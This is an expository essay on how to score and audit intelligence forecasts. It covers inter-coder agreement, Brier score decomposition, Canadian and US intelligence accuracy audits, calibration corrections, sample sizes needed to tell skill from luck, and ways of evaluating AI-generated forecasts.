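Three people read all 14 documents and agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70 between their probabilities. This statistic is 1 when readers agree perfectly and near 0 when the differences between readers are much larger than the differences between events. But one reader's probabilities averaged 71 per cent and another's 62, so the same documents could look more or less confident depending on who read them. Most of the reading took place after the events, so hindsight could have influenced it. The researchers compared these results with those for three documents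 read at the start of the forecast period and found no sign that hindsight had made the forecasts look better.

Readers' own opinions may also influence the probabilities they infer from a report. In the study by Stastny and Lehner, five experienced analysts gave their own forecast on each question, then read the report and inferred the probability it implied. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) found a correlation of 0.52 between the analysts' forecasts and the probabilities they inferred. He argued that the analysts had partly substituted their own beliefs for what the reports implied.

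He may be right, but the correlation alone doesn't prove it. A well-informed reader and a well-informed report will often agree because both describe the same world, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to read the same report twice, so nobody knows how consistent the readings were. An evaluator can reduce the problem by not asking readers for their own forecasts beforehand, and by including some readers who know little about the subject, as Lehner and colleagues recommend.

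### Asking the author

Both methods try to recover a probability that the author could have written down. In a 1983 study cited by Lehner and colleagues, people took "likely" to mean anything from 30 to 80 per cent. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 per cent. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as favourable. The invasion failed, so the chiefs' own figure would have scored 0.09, while a reading of their words as 60 per cent would have scored 0.36.

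Analysts have to state their probabilities when they write an assessment. Asking them years later is not much use, because memory shifts towards what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts remembered their probabilities as 10 to 15 points closer to the outcome than they had been. Lehner and colleagues suspect that analysts also remember "may occur" as meaning "probable" if the event occurred and "improbable" if it did not.

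Analysts have long objected that numbers give readers a false impression of precision, but readers seem to mind less. The Defense Intelligence Agency surveyed 750 readers after it tried printing percentages in 1976 (Marchio 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*). Only 128 replied, but most favoured them, and that July the agency began attaching percentages to all major judgments in one of its product lines.

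Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra precision of numerical forecasts is real, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament funded by the US government. They rounded the forecasts to the midpoints of word categories and measured how much the Brier scores worsened. Rounding to the seven ICD 203 ranges worsened the average forecaster's score by only 0.7 per cent, but the best forecasters' scores by an average of 6.1 per cent. Rounding to three categories, like low, medium and high confidence, worsened scores by an average of 11.8 per cent for all forecasters and 236 per cent for the best.

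These results are a strong argument against vague language but a weaker one against a scale of seven well-defined words, at least for ordinary forecasters. A better reason to ask for numbers is that evaluators don't have to guess what probability each word meant.

### Checking the coders

Two coders should split, sort and number the same text without seeing each other's work. The share of decisions on which they match overstates their agreement, because coders who accept most claims will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

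κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of matching decisions and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders decide which of 100 claims they can score. They both accept 70 and both reject 15, so pₒ is 0.85. One accepts 80 in total and the other 75, so pₑ is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.85.

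The people who decide outcomes need the same check. In the MITRE study, when two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79 per cent of the time. The researchers used this figure to calculate how often each rater was right. If each is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a² + (1 − a)² = 0.79, and a is about 0.88. This calculation assumes that the raters err independently. If both trusted the same mistaken news report, they would agree and both be wrong.

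### What dropping a claim does to the score

Suppose an author makes five claims:

| Stated probability | Did it come true? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | no | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | no | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.64 across the five claims, so the Brier score is 0.128. Lower scores are better, and the author did well compared with two simple baselines. Always saying 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Two of the five claims came true, and always giving that rate of 40 per cent would have scored 0.24.

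Suppose a coder looks back at the 0.7 claim and decides it was too vague to score. The other four gaps add up to 0.15, so the score falls to 0.0375, less than a third of what it was, even though the author's forecasts haven't changed. The coder may be honest, since people tend to quibble more over the wording of a claim that failed than one that came true. To prevent this, the coders have to decide, before anyone knows the outcomes, which claims they can score.

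Scorers will still drop some claims. Lehner's team scored 187 of the 237 events they extracted. Mandel and Barnes could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts in a later Canadian study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). The log should list every dropped claim with the reason, such as a vague event, no usable probability or a condition that was never met.

The evaluator can then test how much the dropped claims matter. In their 2014 study, Mandel and Barnes left out about 20 per cent of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were unclear. When they put these back, counting an unknown outcome as 0.5 and a partial one as 0.25 or 0.75, the Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090. When they put back the forecasts worded with "could" or "might" and treated each as 50 per cent, it came to 0.097. These scores were still good, but the first check was lenient, because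 a forecast scored against an outcome of 0.5 can never do worse than 0.25. In the five-claim example, that check would give the author 0.038 and show almost nothing wrong. A stricter evaluator would score the dropped claim first as true and then as false, and report the range, here 0.048 to 0.128.

Rewording can mislead too. If a coder rewrites the last two claims as "this will not happen", at 0.7 and 0.9, the author's score stays at 0.128. But four of the five claims are now true, so always giving the new base rate of 80 per cent scores 0.16 instead of 0.24, and the author's lead over that method shrinks although the forecasts are the same. The coders need a rule for negative claims that they apply to every author they compare.

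### When an AI system writes the paper

When requesting an assessment from an AI system, the evaluator can require a probability, a deadline, a rule for judging the outcome and a source of evidence for every key judgment. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) lists prompts that tell a model to give its forecast as a single percentage, one of which first asks for reasons for and against.

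The system should state its probabilities while it writes the paper. If the evaluator asks for them afterwards, the system may make a fresh forecast instead of reporting the one behind the text, as Mandel suspected the human readers did. The evaluator can then remove the numbers and ask a few people what probabilities the prose implies. If the system's figure was 60 per cent and the readers infer 85, the writing overstates the case, and a decision-maker would have acted on the 85. The evaluator should score both figures, the first to assess the system's judgment and the second to assess its writing.

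An evaluator can ask a model for the whole assessment ten times, each in a fresh session with no stored record of the others, and compare the probabilities. A human analyst would probably remember the first answer. If the model's probability for Northland's exercise ranges from 55 to 95 per cent, the "very likely" in the delivered paper was partly due to luck, though stable answers can also be wrong.

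The system can also restate its paper as a list of claims, which saves the coders much of the work of splitting the text themselves. A person should check each line against the original sentence, since a model could also turn "determined to" into "will". They should also look for sentences that have no matching line.

Language models can also help to judge outcomes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested models both as writers of forecasting questions and as judges of the answers. Their system read 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and drafted 14,073 questions with precise rules. Other models checked the drafts for quality, vagueness and whether a model could decide them. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about a quarter of them on international security, diplomacy over Gaza or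 Iran's nuclear programme. Months later, three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent with web access decided each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 was brought in when they disagreed.

An expert checked 100 of the verdicts by hand and found four errors. In two, the models gave the wrong answer, and in the other two they answered questions that should have been declared void. On their own, the Gemini copies would not have voided any of the 1,499 questions. They tended to rely on search-result snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source.

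That is a good result for deciding outcomes, but it is weak evidence of how well a system can extract claims from an assessment. The system could discard nearly nine drafts in ten and keep the clearest. An evaluator who did that to someone else's key judgments would leave most of them unscored.

The expert took 13 minutes to check each question, with AI assistance. Smith's figures imply about 1,300 judgments a year, which one person could check at that rate in about seven working weeks, though Smith's judgments were vaguer and often concerned secrets.

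Copies of one model are also poor substitutes for two independent coders. The two Gemini copies with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while the copy with different instructions disagreed with each of them on 100 or more. Identical copies agree partly because they share the same tendencies, so at least one of the two coders should be a person or a different model.

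## Scoring thousands of forecasts: the statistical audits

Once coders have turned old assessments into claims with probabilities and outcomes, an evaluator can do the calculations that Smith gave up on. Researchers have done this for a Canadian intelligence office and for a small set of American and commercial documents. A much larger survey measured how well national security officials judge probabilities on the spot, and their faults differed from the analysts'.

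### A Canadian division's record

The most thorough of these audits covers the fifteen analysts of the Middle East and Africa Division in Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for senior officials across the government. Mandel and Barnes collected 3,881 judgments from the division's reports from March 2005 to December 2011. About 60 per cent were unconditional forecasts, 15 per cent were conditional forecasts, and the rest were explanations, such as the probable cause of an event. They scored only the unconditional forecasts that had a usable probability and a clear outcome, so the results cover 1,514 judgments, about two-fifths of the total.

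Two subject experts from outside the division decided whether the forecast events had happened. Each judged a separate share of the forecasts. On 50 that both judged, they agreed 90 per cent of the time. A forecast that appeared among the key judgments and again later in the same report counted once. Managers reviewed every forecast and analysts usually consulted colleagues and other officials, so the scores reflect the office's performance more than any one analyst's.

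The scores were good. The mean Brier score was 0.074, and 94 per cent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of discrimination, was also 0.94. This means that if one event that happened and one that did not are picked at random, there is a 94 per cent chance that the analysts had given the first a higher probability, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

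### What the 76 per cent measures

The figure from this audit that sounds most like a success rate is 76 per cent, and it isn't one. Mandel and Barnes report that the forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variance in outcomes. To see what that means, one has to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = VI − DI + CI

VI = ō(1 − ō)

DI = (1/N) × Σ Nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

CI = (1/N) × Σ Nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)²

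Here ō is the base rate across all N forecasts. Forecasts with the same stated probability form a group, such as all the 75 per cent forecasts. Group k has Nₖ forecasts, a stated probability fₖ, and an event rate ōₖ, which is the share of its events that happened. VI is the score a forecaster would get by giving the base rate every time. DI measures discrimination and grows as the groups' event rates move away from the base rate. CI is the penalty for bad calibration and is zero when every group's stated probability matches its event rate.

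In the Canadian audit, 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. The analysts removed 76 per cent of the uncertainty left by the base rate (0.182 divided by 0.240) by sorting events into more and less likely ones.

The analyst in the first section, who put 20 questions at 80 per cent and 80 questions at 5 per cent, shows how explaining variance differs from being right. Sixteen events happened in the first group and four in the second, so the analyst was on the right side of 50 per cent in 92 cases out of 100. DI was 0.09 and VI was 0.16, so the forecasts explained 56 per cent of the variance. Someone who answered "no" to all 100 questions would have been right 80 times and explained none of it. The timid colleague, who sorted the questions into the same two groups but put them at 55 and 45 per cent, also explained 56 per cent. The colleague's worse score came entirely from CI, which was 0.14.

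An evaluator who wants a number for a general reader should probably use the 94 per cent, as Mandel did when he wrote about the audit in Policy Options. But that figure overstates forecasting skill when events are rare, and it treats forecasts of 60 and 90 per cent the same.

### Too timid, most of all on hard questions

The little calibration error there was came mainly from underconfidence. On average, the stated probabilities were 7.6 points closer to 50 per cent than they should have been. The analysts still took a side, usually the right one, since few of their forecasts were between 40 and 60 per cent.

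Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, with an area under the curve of 0.951 against 0.909. Analysts generally counted as senior after four years in the secretariat. Seven of the fifteen qualified, two of them partway through the study, and senior analysts wrote 68 per cent of the forecasts. Barnes, who had run the division, decided who was senior, and nobody assigned questions at random, so some of the gap may come from differences in the questions the two groups worked on. Still, the result differs from Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, in which experience made no difference.

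Analysts discriminated better on the forecasts that coders rated easier (0.966) than on the harder ones (0.913). Their median underconfidence was 10.6 points on the harder forecasts and 4.4 on the easier ones, which is surprising because people are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Median underconfidence was also higher for forecasts that mattered more to policy, at 7.1 points compared with 4.4 for those that mattered less.

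Mandel and Barnes attribute this to accountability. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and a wrong forecast on an important subject has worse consequences. They consider underconfidence less harmful than overconfidence, which is surely right for a single mistake. But it also meant that forecasts understated the analysts' knowledge most on the subjects where ministers needed it most.

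### Were the questions easy?

The Canadian results look startlingly good next to those of Tetlock's 2005 study, in which the best political forecasters explained about 20 per cent of the variance in outcomes and the experts were overconfident. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that the two studies were not directly comparable. Tetlock's experts had answered anonymously and had done worst on long-range questions, often five years or more ahead. In the Canadian set, 59 per cent of forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96 per cent less than a year, and the analysts' managers knew who had written each one. The best teams in a tournament run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm had scored about as well as the Canadians when forecasting over similar periods.

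Tetlock and Mellers worried mainly that a good Brier score may only reflect easy questions. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which requires being both nearly certain and right. The rest must then have averaged at least 0.14 or so, which is respectable but much less remarkable than the overall 0.074. The coders labelled 55 per cent of the questions "harder", but only afterwards, and Tetlock and Mellers asked, "Harder than what?" Like Friedman and Zeckhauser, they would have raters judge difficulty in advance, though they admit that this means predicting how unpredictable something is.

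They gave the example of a question about whether China and Japan would have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by some date. If no clash occurs, a rater may call the question easy, although one nervous junior officer could have changed the outcome. They also pointed out that the Brier score treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, so an analyst whose only miss was a third world war would still have an excellent score.

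Mandel was also cautious, writing in Policy Options that the studies differed in too many ways for quick explanations. He distrusted both those who would declare victory for the intelligence agencies and those who would explain the results away. The 2017 study came closest to a full answer. Mandel and Barnes could code 2,013 of its 3,622 forecasts, and they again found very good calibration and discrimination, with analysts underconfident.

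This time they tested whether easy questions explained the result. They reasoned that analysts would not fill a report's key judgments with trivia, and found that forecasts among the key judgments were as good as the rest. They also reasoned that easy questions would be the ones on which analysts were almost sure, at 5 per cent or below or 95 per cent or above. Those forecasts discriminated less well than the others and were no better calibrated. Finally, they put back the 1,609 forecasts they had been unable to code, treating each as a 50 per cent forecast, and the whole set still did far better than various kinds of guesswork.

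These are sensible tests, and they make it unlikely that the good scores came from padding with easy forecasts. But I don't think they show how hard the forecasts were by any outside standard, because each test compares forecasts with others from the same office.

 A stronger test would give the same questions, on the same day, to well-informed outsiders with no access to secrets.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian work and reanalysed the data. The forecasts were highly accurate and underconfident whether or not the analysts had attached numbers to their words. But accuracy fell substantially when Mandel and Irwin assumed that readers interpreted the probability words in their own way instead of using the division's scale. An office can therefore score very well without its readers benefiting, and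 they recommend printing the numbers.

### MITRE's ten documents

The American evidence is more limited. Lehner and colleagues applied their method, in which readers infer the probabilities a text implies, to ten documents from 2006 and 2007. Eight came from the commercial publishers Stratfor and Jane's and covered Iran, South Africa and Sudan. The other two were the declassified key judgments of National Intelligence Estimates on Iraq's stability and on global terrorism.

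The outcomes of 144 forecasts could be determined. Events forecast in stronger language happened more often, with a correlation of 0.89 across the seven probability levels that had at least five forecasts each. Of the 34 forecasts that readers put at about 80 per cent, 28 (82 per cent) came true. Of the 15 at about 60 per cent, 7 came true, where perfect calibration would have given 9. At six of the seven levels, events happened less often than the text implied, so the documents were slightly overconfident.

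That last finding is fragile. The typical gap between stated certainty and outcome was about ten points, barely more than the nine-point difference between two readers in the team's later study. The estimates looked much like the commercial products, but Lehner and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from ten documents, only two of them estimates. They had argued that analysts, like many other experts, probably overrate their own accuracy, but they reported that the data were "completely inconsistent with our hypothesis".

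### Officials who were sure and wrong

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, at four institutions including the US National War College. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

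Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave 10 per cent were true 32 per cent of the time. When they claimed certainty, at 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them would have scored better by answering 50 per cent throughout. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their bad calibration hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped.

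They also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 such pairs, the sum averaged 110 per cent, and it was above 100 for 244 of them. Using words instead of numbers did not help much, as statements officials called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time.

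### Why analysts and officials err in opposite directions

Part of the answer is that the two groups did different work. Friedman's officials answered quickly, on subjects someone else had chosen, and he says the survey measures their intuitions, not finished analysis. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own region, had time to consult, and chose what to forecast, so an analyst who had no idea whether a ceasefire would hold could leave it out of the paper.

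Accountability may explain the rest, but the evidence for it is mixed. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on the populations of large cities, expecting them to be overconfident. When asked for ranges they were 90 per cent sure contained the true figures, the analysts were overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow. On true-or-false questions, the same analysts were underconfident. Nobody held them to account in either task, so accountability cannot explain the difference, and the form of the question evidently matters too.

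The analysts then took a three-to-four-hour commercial calibration course. It made them less confident on both kinds of question, which improved their ranges but worsened their underconfidence on the true-or-false questions. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) had feared roughly this in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*. They argued that intelligence training constantly warns against overconfidence but hardly mentions underconfidence, so analysts may respond by moving every estimate towards 50 per cent.

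Analysts can also be overconfident. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. An evaluator has to measure the direction of a bias because it can't be inferred from the author's profession.

### Correcting a bias with a formula

Once an evaluator has measured a consistent bias, arithmetic can remove much of it without retraining anyone. Mandel and Barnes used this formula:

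t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the analyst's probability, t is the corrected one, and a is a constant. The formula moves probabilities away from 50 per cent when a is above 1, which corrects underconfidence, and toward 50 per cent when a is below 1. The researchers tried values from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 gave the best calibration for the Canadian division.

Take a forecast of 75 per cent. The odds are 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power 2.2 gives about 11.2, so the corrected odds are 11.2 to 1, and 11.2 / 12.2 is about 92 per cent. The division's scale has no 92, so Mandel and Barnes moved each result to the nearest point the analysts could have used:

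| Analyst's figure | After the formula | Nearest point on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 25% | 8% | 10% |
| 40% | 29% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 100% |

The typical gap between stated probability and event rate fell from 12.7 points to 4.2 with the formula and to 4.6 with the rounded version. The Brier score would fall from 0.074 to about 0.060, entirely because of better calibration. The formula keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot help an author who doesn't know which events are likelier.

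The rounded version turns "almost certain" into certain, and a policymaker would be right to distrust an office that never admits a 1 per cent chance of error. Mandel and Barnes also measured the improvement on the same forecasts they had used to choose 2.2, so a fair test would use the division's forecasts from the next few years. They advise other agencies to study their own records before using the number, and they note that readers who already treat a cautious office's forecasts as more certain than stated would correct twice.

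A single constant treats 10 and 90 per cent alike, so it can't correct the lean towards "yes" among Friedman's officials. Multiplying the corrected odds by a second constant can. With a at 0.24 and the multiplier at 0.79, 90 per cent becomes 57 and 10 per cent becomes 32, as the survey found. Friedman achieved a cruder correction by giving some officials, picked at random, a short note about how overconfident earlier groups had been. After about two minutes with the note, they averaged 0.274, better than the others' 0.291, almost entirely because they became more cautious. They would still have scored better by always saying 50 per cent.

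He also advises officials to treat "likely" as closer to 60 per cent than 90, in their own judgments and in advice from others. A minister who did that with the Canadian division's reports would have adjusted the probabilities in the wrong direction.

### What an audit of an AI system would need

An agency could audit an AI system in the same way, provided it kept every assessment the system delivered. Where people edit the drafts, the agency should keep both the system's draft and the edited version and score them separately. The Canadian scores measured the performance of a whole office, including its managers, but an agency deciding how far to trust an AI system needs to know what the system contributed.

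Experienced analysts should answer the same questions as the system on the same day, before anyone knows the outcomes, so that their scores can be compared fairly. The evaluator can also ask the system, in separate fresh sessions, how likely an event is to happen and how likely it is not to happen, and check whether the two probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Friedman needed hundreds of officials for this test, but running it on a model costs almost nothing.

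The evaluator should then break the results down by difficulty, importance and time frame. The evaluator should also check whether the model hedges more on important subjects. It has no manager to face, but it may have learned the habit from text by people who did.

Any correction formula would apply only to the model version that produced the forecasts. The Canadians had almost seven years of reports from one small team, while a supplier may replace a model within months. After each change the evaluator has to measure the bias again, because the old correction could increase the error if the new model is biased in the opposite direction.

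World Monitor, which publishes AI-generated geopolitical and economic forecasts, has tried something of this kind. In July 2026 it released a scorecard of 32 of its own forecasts. Its founder now reports that an audit found scoring errors and that the company withdrew the figures in October (Habib 2026, *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*). The company deserves some credit for disclosing this, but 32 forecasts would have been a small sample even if they had been scored correctly.

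## How many judgments it takes to tell skill from luck

A human analyst may need two years to produce as many scorable forecasts as the 32 on World Monitor's scorecard. The Canadian division's 1,514 scored forecasts come to about 100 for each of its fifteen analysts, or fifteen a year if they all stayed throughout. Only a few of those will have been about a war or the fall of a government. Intelligence products also contain few scorable forecasts. Lehner and colleagues found 144 in ten products. Calibration looked worst for forecasts that readers judged about 50 per cent likely, but there were only eight of those.

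Politicians and the public mostly remember the failures. In 2011 Congress held hearings on why the intelligence agencies had not foreseen the Arab Spring. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the region's own leaders had not foreseen how far the uprisings would spread. They quote the intelligence scholar Kristan Wheaton, who compares this focus on failures to a football coach watching the game film only when his team has lost.

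This misleads because even an excellent analyst will probably have at least one failure. Suppose an analyst makes twenty important, independent claims in a career, gives each a 90 per cent chance, and is right about such claims 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all twenty come true is 0.9 to the power 20, or 12 per cent, which leaves an 88 per cent chance of at least one failure for a committee to investigate. Friedman and Zeckhauser worry about the analyst who usually does well but gets "a 'big one' wrong". If nobody has tracked the rest of the work, a manager can't tell whether that analyst deserves the benefit of the doubt.

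Reviewing a single failure is still useful. If analysts give a peace process a very small chance of success and peace follows, Lehner and colleagues would send the reasoning to a critical review. But the review doesn't give a policymaker a reason to trust the next estimate. For that, he needs to know how often events happen when the agency gives them a "very small chance".

### Twenty claims at 90 per cent

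Suppose an evaluator finds twenty claims that an analyst put at 90 per cent, and sixteen came true. That is 80 per cent, so the analyst looks overconfident. But a perfectly calibrated analyst would sometimes do this badly by chance. If the claims are independent, the chance of exactly k successes is:

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1²⁰⁻ᵏ

If a calibrated analyst makes twenty independent claims, each with 90 per cent confidence, the chances that 20, 19, 18 and 17 of them are right are 0.122, 0.270, 0.285 and 0.190. These add up to 0.867, so the analyst gets sixteen or fewer right about 13 per cent of the time. With 100 such claims, a calibrated analyst would get 80 or fewer right only about once in 500 tries, even though 80 out of 100 is the same success rate as 16 out of 20.

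The opposite mistake, passing an overconfident analyst, is more likely. An analyst whose "90 per cent" claims come true only 80 per cent of the time will still get seventeen or more out of twenty right about 41 per cent of the time. To wrongly accuse fewer than 5 per cent of well-calibrated analysts, an evaluator can accuse only those who get fifteen or fewer right, and will then catch this overconfident analyst only 37 per cent of the time.

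A large test can have the same problem, because the reliability of a calibration measurement depends on the number of forecasts at each level of probability. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions. Claude's calibration curve had a spike between 50 and 60 per cent, where it had made only three forecasts and all three events had happened. A calibrated forecaster who gave three events a 55 per cent chance would see all three happen one time in six.

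### Comparing two forecasters

An agency choosing between two analysts, or between an analyst and an AI system, needs to know whether one really has the better Brier score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two language models, and it works for people too. If both answer every question once, it comes to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)² ≈ 7.85 × (s / d)²

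Here d is the gap in average score that the evaluator wants to be able to detect. To find s, the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's squared error from the other's on each question and takes the standard deviation of those differences. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a gap that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does. With s at 0.2:

| Gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
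|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 31 |
| 0.05 | about 126 |
| 0.02 | about 785 |

So 32 forecasts could reveal a gap of 0.10, which is larger than the Canadian division's entire score of 0.074. An analyst making fifteen forecasts a year would need more than eight years to make 126.

A standard deviation of 0.2 for the difference in scores is about right for two forecasters who usually disagree by 20 points. If an event has a true chance of 60 per cent, a forecaster who says 60 has an expected score of 0.24, and one who says 80 has an expected score of 0.28. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.196. If every question were like this one, the evaluator would need about 188 of them to show that the second forecaster was worse, even though that forecaster is 20 points out every time.

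Both forecasters should also answer the same questions. *ForecastBench* (2024), a public test of AI forecasters, explains why with an extreme case. If one model beats another by the same tiny amount on every question, a question-by-question comparison will reveal the gap however much the scores vary from question to question. Suppose instead that two analysts' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5. On shared questions, the difference between their scores also has a standard deviation of 0.2, and each analyst needs about 126 questions to reveal a gap of 0.05. On separate questions the correlation is lost, and each needs about 251. Analysts normally cover different countries, so an agency would have to set the shared questions specially.

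### Sixty questions about six crises

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, and questions about foreign affairs rarely are. Whether Northland holds its exercise, recalls its ambassador or closes the strait to Eastmark depends largely on what one president decides, so a forecaster who misreads him will get several answers wrong at once.

Suppose an evaluator has sixty questions, ten from each of six crises, and the scores within a crisis have a correlation of 0.3. The number of independent questions they are worth is:

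effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per crisis and ρ is the correlation, so the effective number is 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 16. Writing more questions about the same six crises hardly helps. Even 6,000 questions would count as fewer than 20, because the effective number can't exceed the number of crises divided by the correlation.

Miller measured the effect of having questions that share a passage, using a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error, which measures how far the average score could be off by chance, about three times as large. The test therefore measured the average score about as precisely as 1,030 independent questions would.

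*ForecastBench* acknowledges in its statistical notes that its tests treat every question as independent and may therefore overstate confidence that two models differ. It cites the variety of its questions as some reassurance. But in one breakdown of the benchmark, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflict, so how much that variety helps depends on how many of those questions go into each test.

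### Getting more from a short record

The obvious way to get a larger sample is to pool analysts. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that an evaluator can score a person, a team, an agency or all the agencies together. Pooling gave the Canadian audit enough forecasts to reveal underconfidence of a few points, which no single analyst's record could have shown reliably. But a minister cannot tell from a pooled score which analyst to believe, and colleagues who write about the same uprising make correlated errors. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest marking each judgment's priority in advance, to see how an office does on the most important ones. This is sensible but shrinks the sample again. If one Canadian forecast in ten had been marked top priority, there would have been about 150 in seven years.

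Another remedy is to score short-range questions linked to the long-range one that matters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, defend this against the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had attacked forecasting tournaments as useless for rare disasters. In those tournaments IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, asked more than 400 questions in four years about events that its question writers had judged 10 to 90 per cent likely. Tetlock and his co-authors argue that a question about a small naval skirmish can give early warning of a war when forecasts of the war itself could not be scored in time. They concede that the gains from their methods will probably shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly.

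The weak point is the link between the questions. Suppose an analyst thinks Northland has a 5 per cent chance of invading Eastmark within five years. She thinks Northland would call up reservists this year with 80 per cent probability if an invasion is coming and 20 per cent if not. She therefore forecasts a 23 per cent chance of a call-up, which the evaluator can score by December. If the call-up happens, her chance of invasion rises to 17 per cent, and if it doesn't, it falls to about 1 per cent. Both figures depend on the 80 and the 20, which nobody has scored. She could be excellent at forecasting call-ups and still be wrong about what they imply about an invasion. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, would ask top forecasters which short questions are the most informative and score them on how well they predict each other's views. That would let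 forecasters debate the link, but the evidence for it would still be opinion.

Evaluators can also check whether related answers are consistent, without waiting for events. Suppose a system gives Eastmark a 40 per cent chance of signing the basing agreement. It puts the chance that Northland closes the strait at 65 per cent if Eastmark signs and 10 per cent if not. The overall chance of closure must then be 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 32 per cent. If the system's direct estimate is 15 per cent, at least one of its four numbers is wrong. This check is valuable because it covers conditional claims, which events often leave untested.

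*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* compared several such checks with the Brier scores of a range of AI forecasters, and found that some correlated strongly with the scores and others correlated little. The comparison left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger than it was. Failing a check proves that a forecaster has made an error, but passing is only weak evidence of skill, because beliefs can be coherent and still false, as a conspiracy theorist's can be. Even a check that correlates strongly with accuracy therefore can't replace scoring forecasts against outcomes.

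A forecaster's revisions offer another test. A forecaster who takes proper account of the evidence can't expect her probability to rise or fall on balance, because if she did, she should change it now. So the squared changes in her forecast should, on average, add up to the fall in p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose a forecast goes from 30 per cent to 60, 25, 70 and then 20. The squared changes add up to 0.665, but p(1 − p) has fallen only from 0.21 to 0.16, which justifies 0.05. A single question isn't enough to show that the forecaster is overreacting to news, since real events sometimes lurch back and forth, but the same excess on average over many questions is. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers cite a 2020 study whose title includes the phrase "incremental belief updaters are better forecasters". The test can't detect someone who ignores the news, because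 a forecast that never moves passes it until the event resolves.

AI systems need extra care here because their answers vary from run to run. If each daily answer is off by a random 5 points or so, the noise adds about 0.005 a day to the squared changes, or 0.45 over 90 days, which is more than would be justified on any question. Averaging ten runs a day cuts the 90-day total to 0.045.

### Scoring against a panel

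The most ambitious remedy for missing outcomes is to score forecasters against the judgment of other forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring*, a 2021 preprint by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, proposes dividing people with strong track records into two groups that don't communicate, and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Forecasters don't know what the other group will say, so their best guess is what careful people would conclude from the evidence, and they find that out by examining it carefully themselves.

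The scheme can fail if forecasters expect each other to be lazy, because if they all answer zero without doing any work, they all match and all win. Karger and colleagues show that this can't last if the prize is large enough and the forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard. They also worry that forecasters will collude, or will shade their answers towards a bias they expect in the other group.

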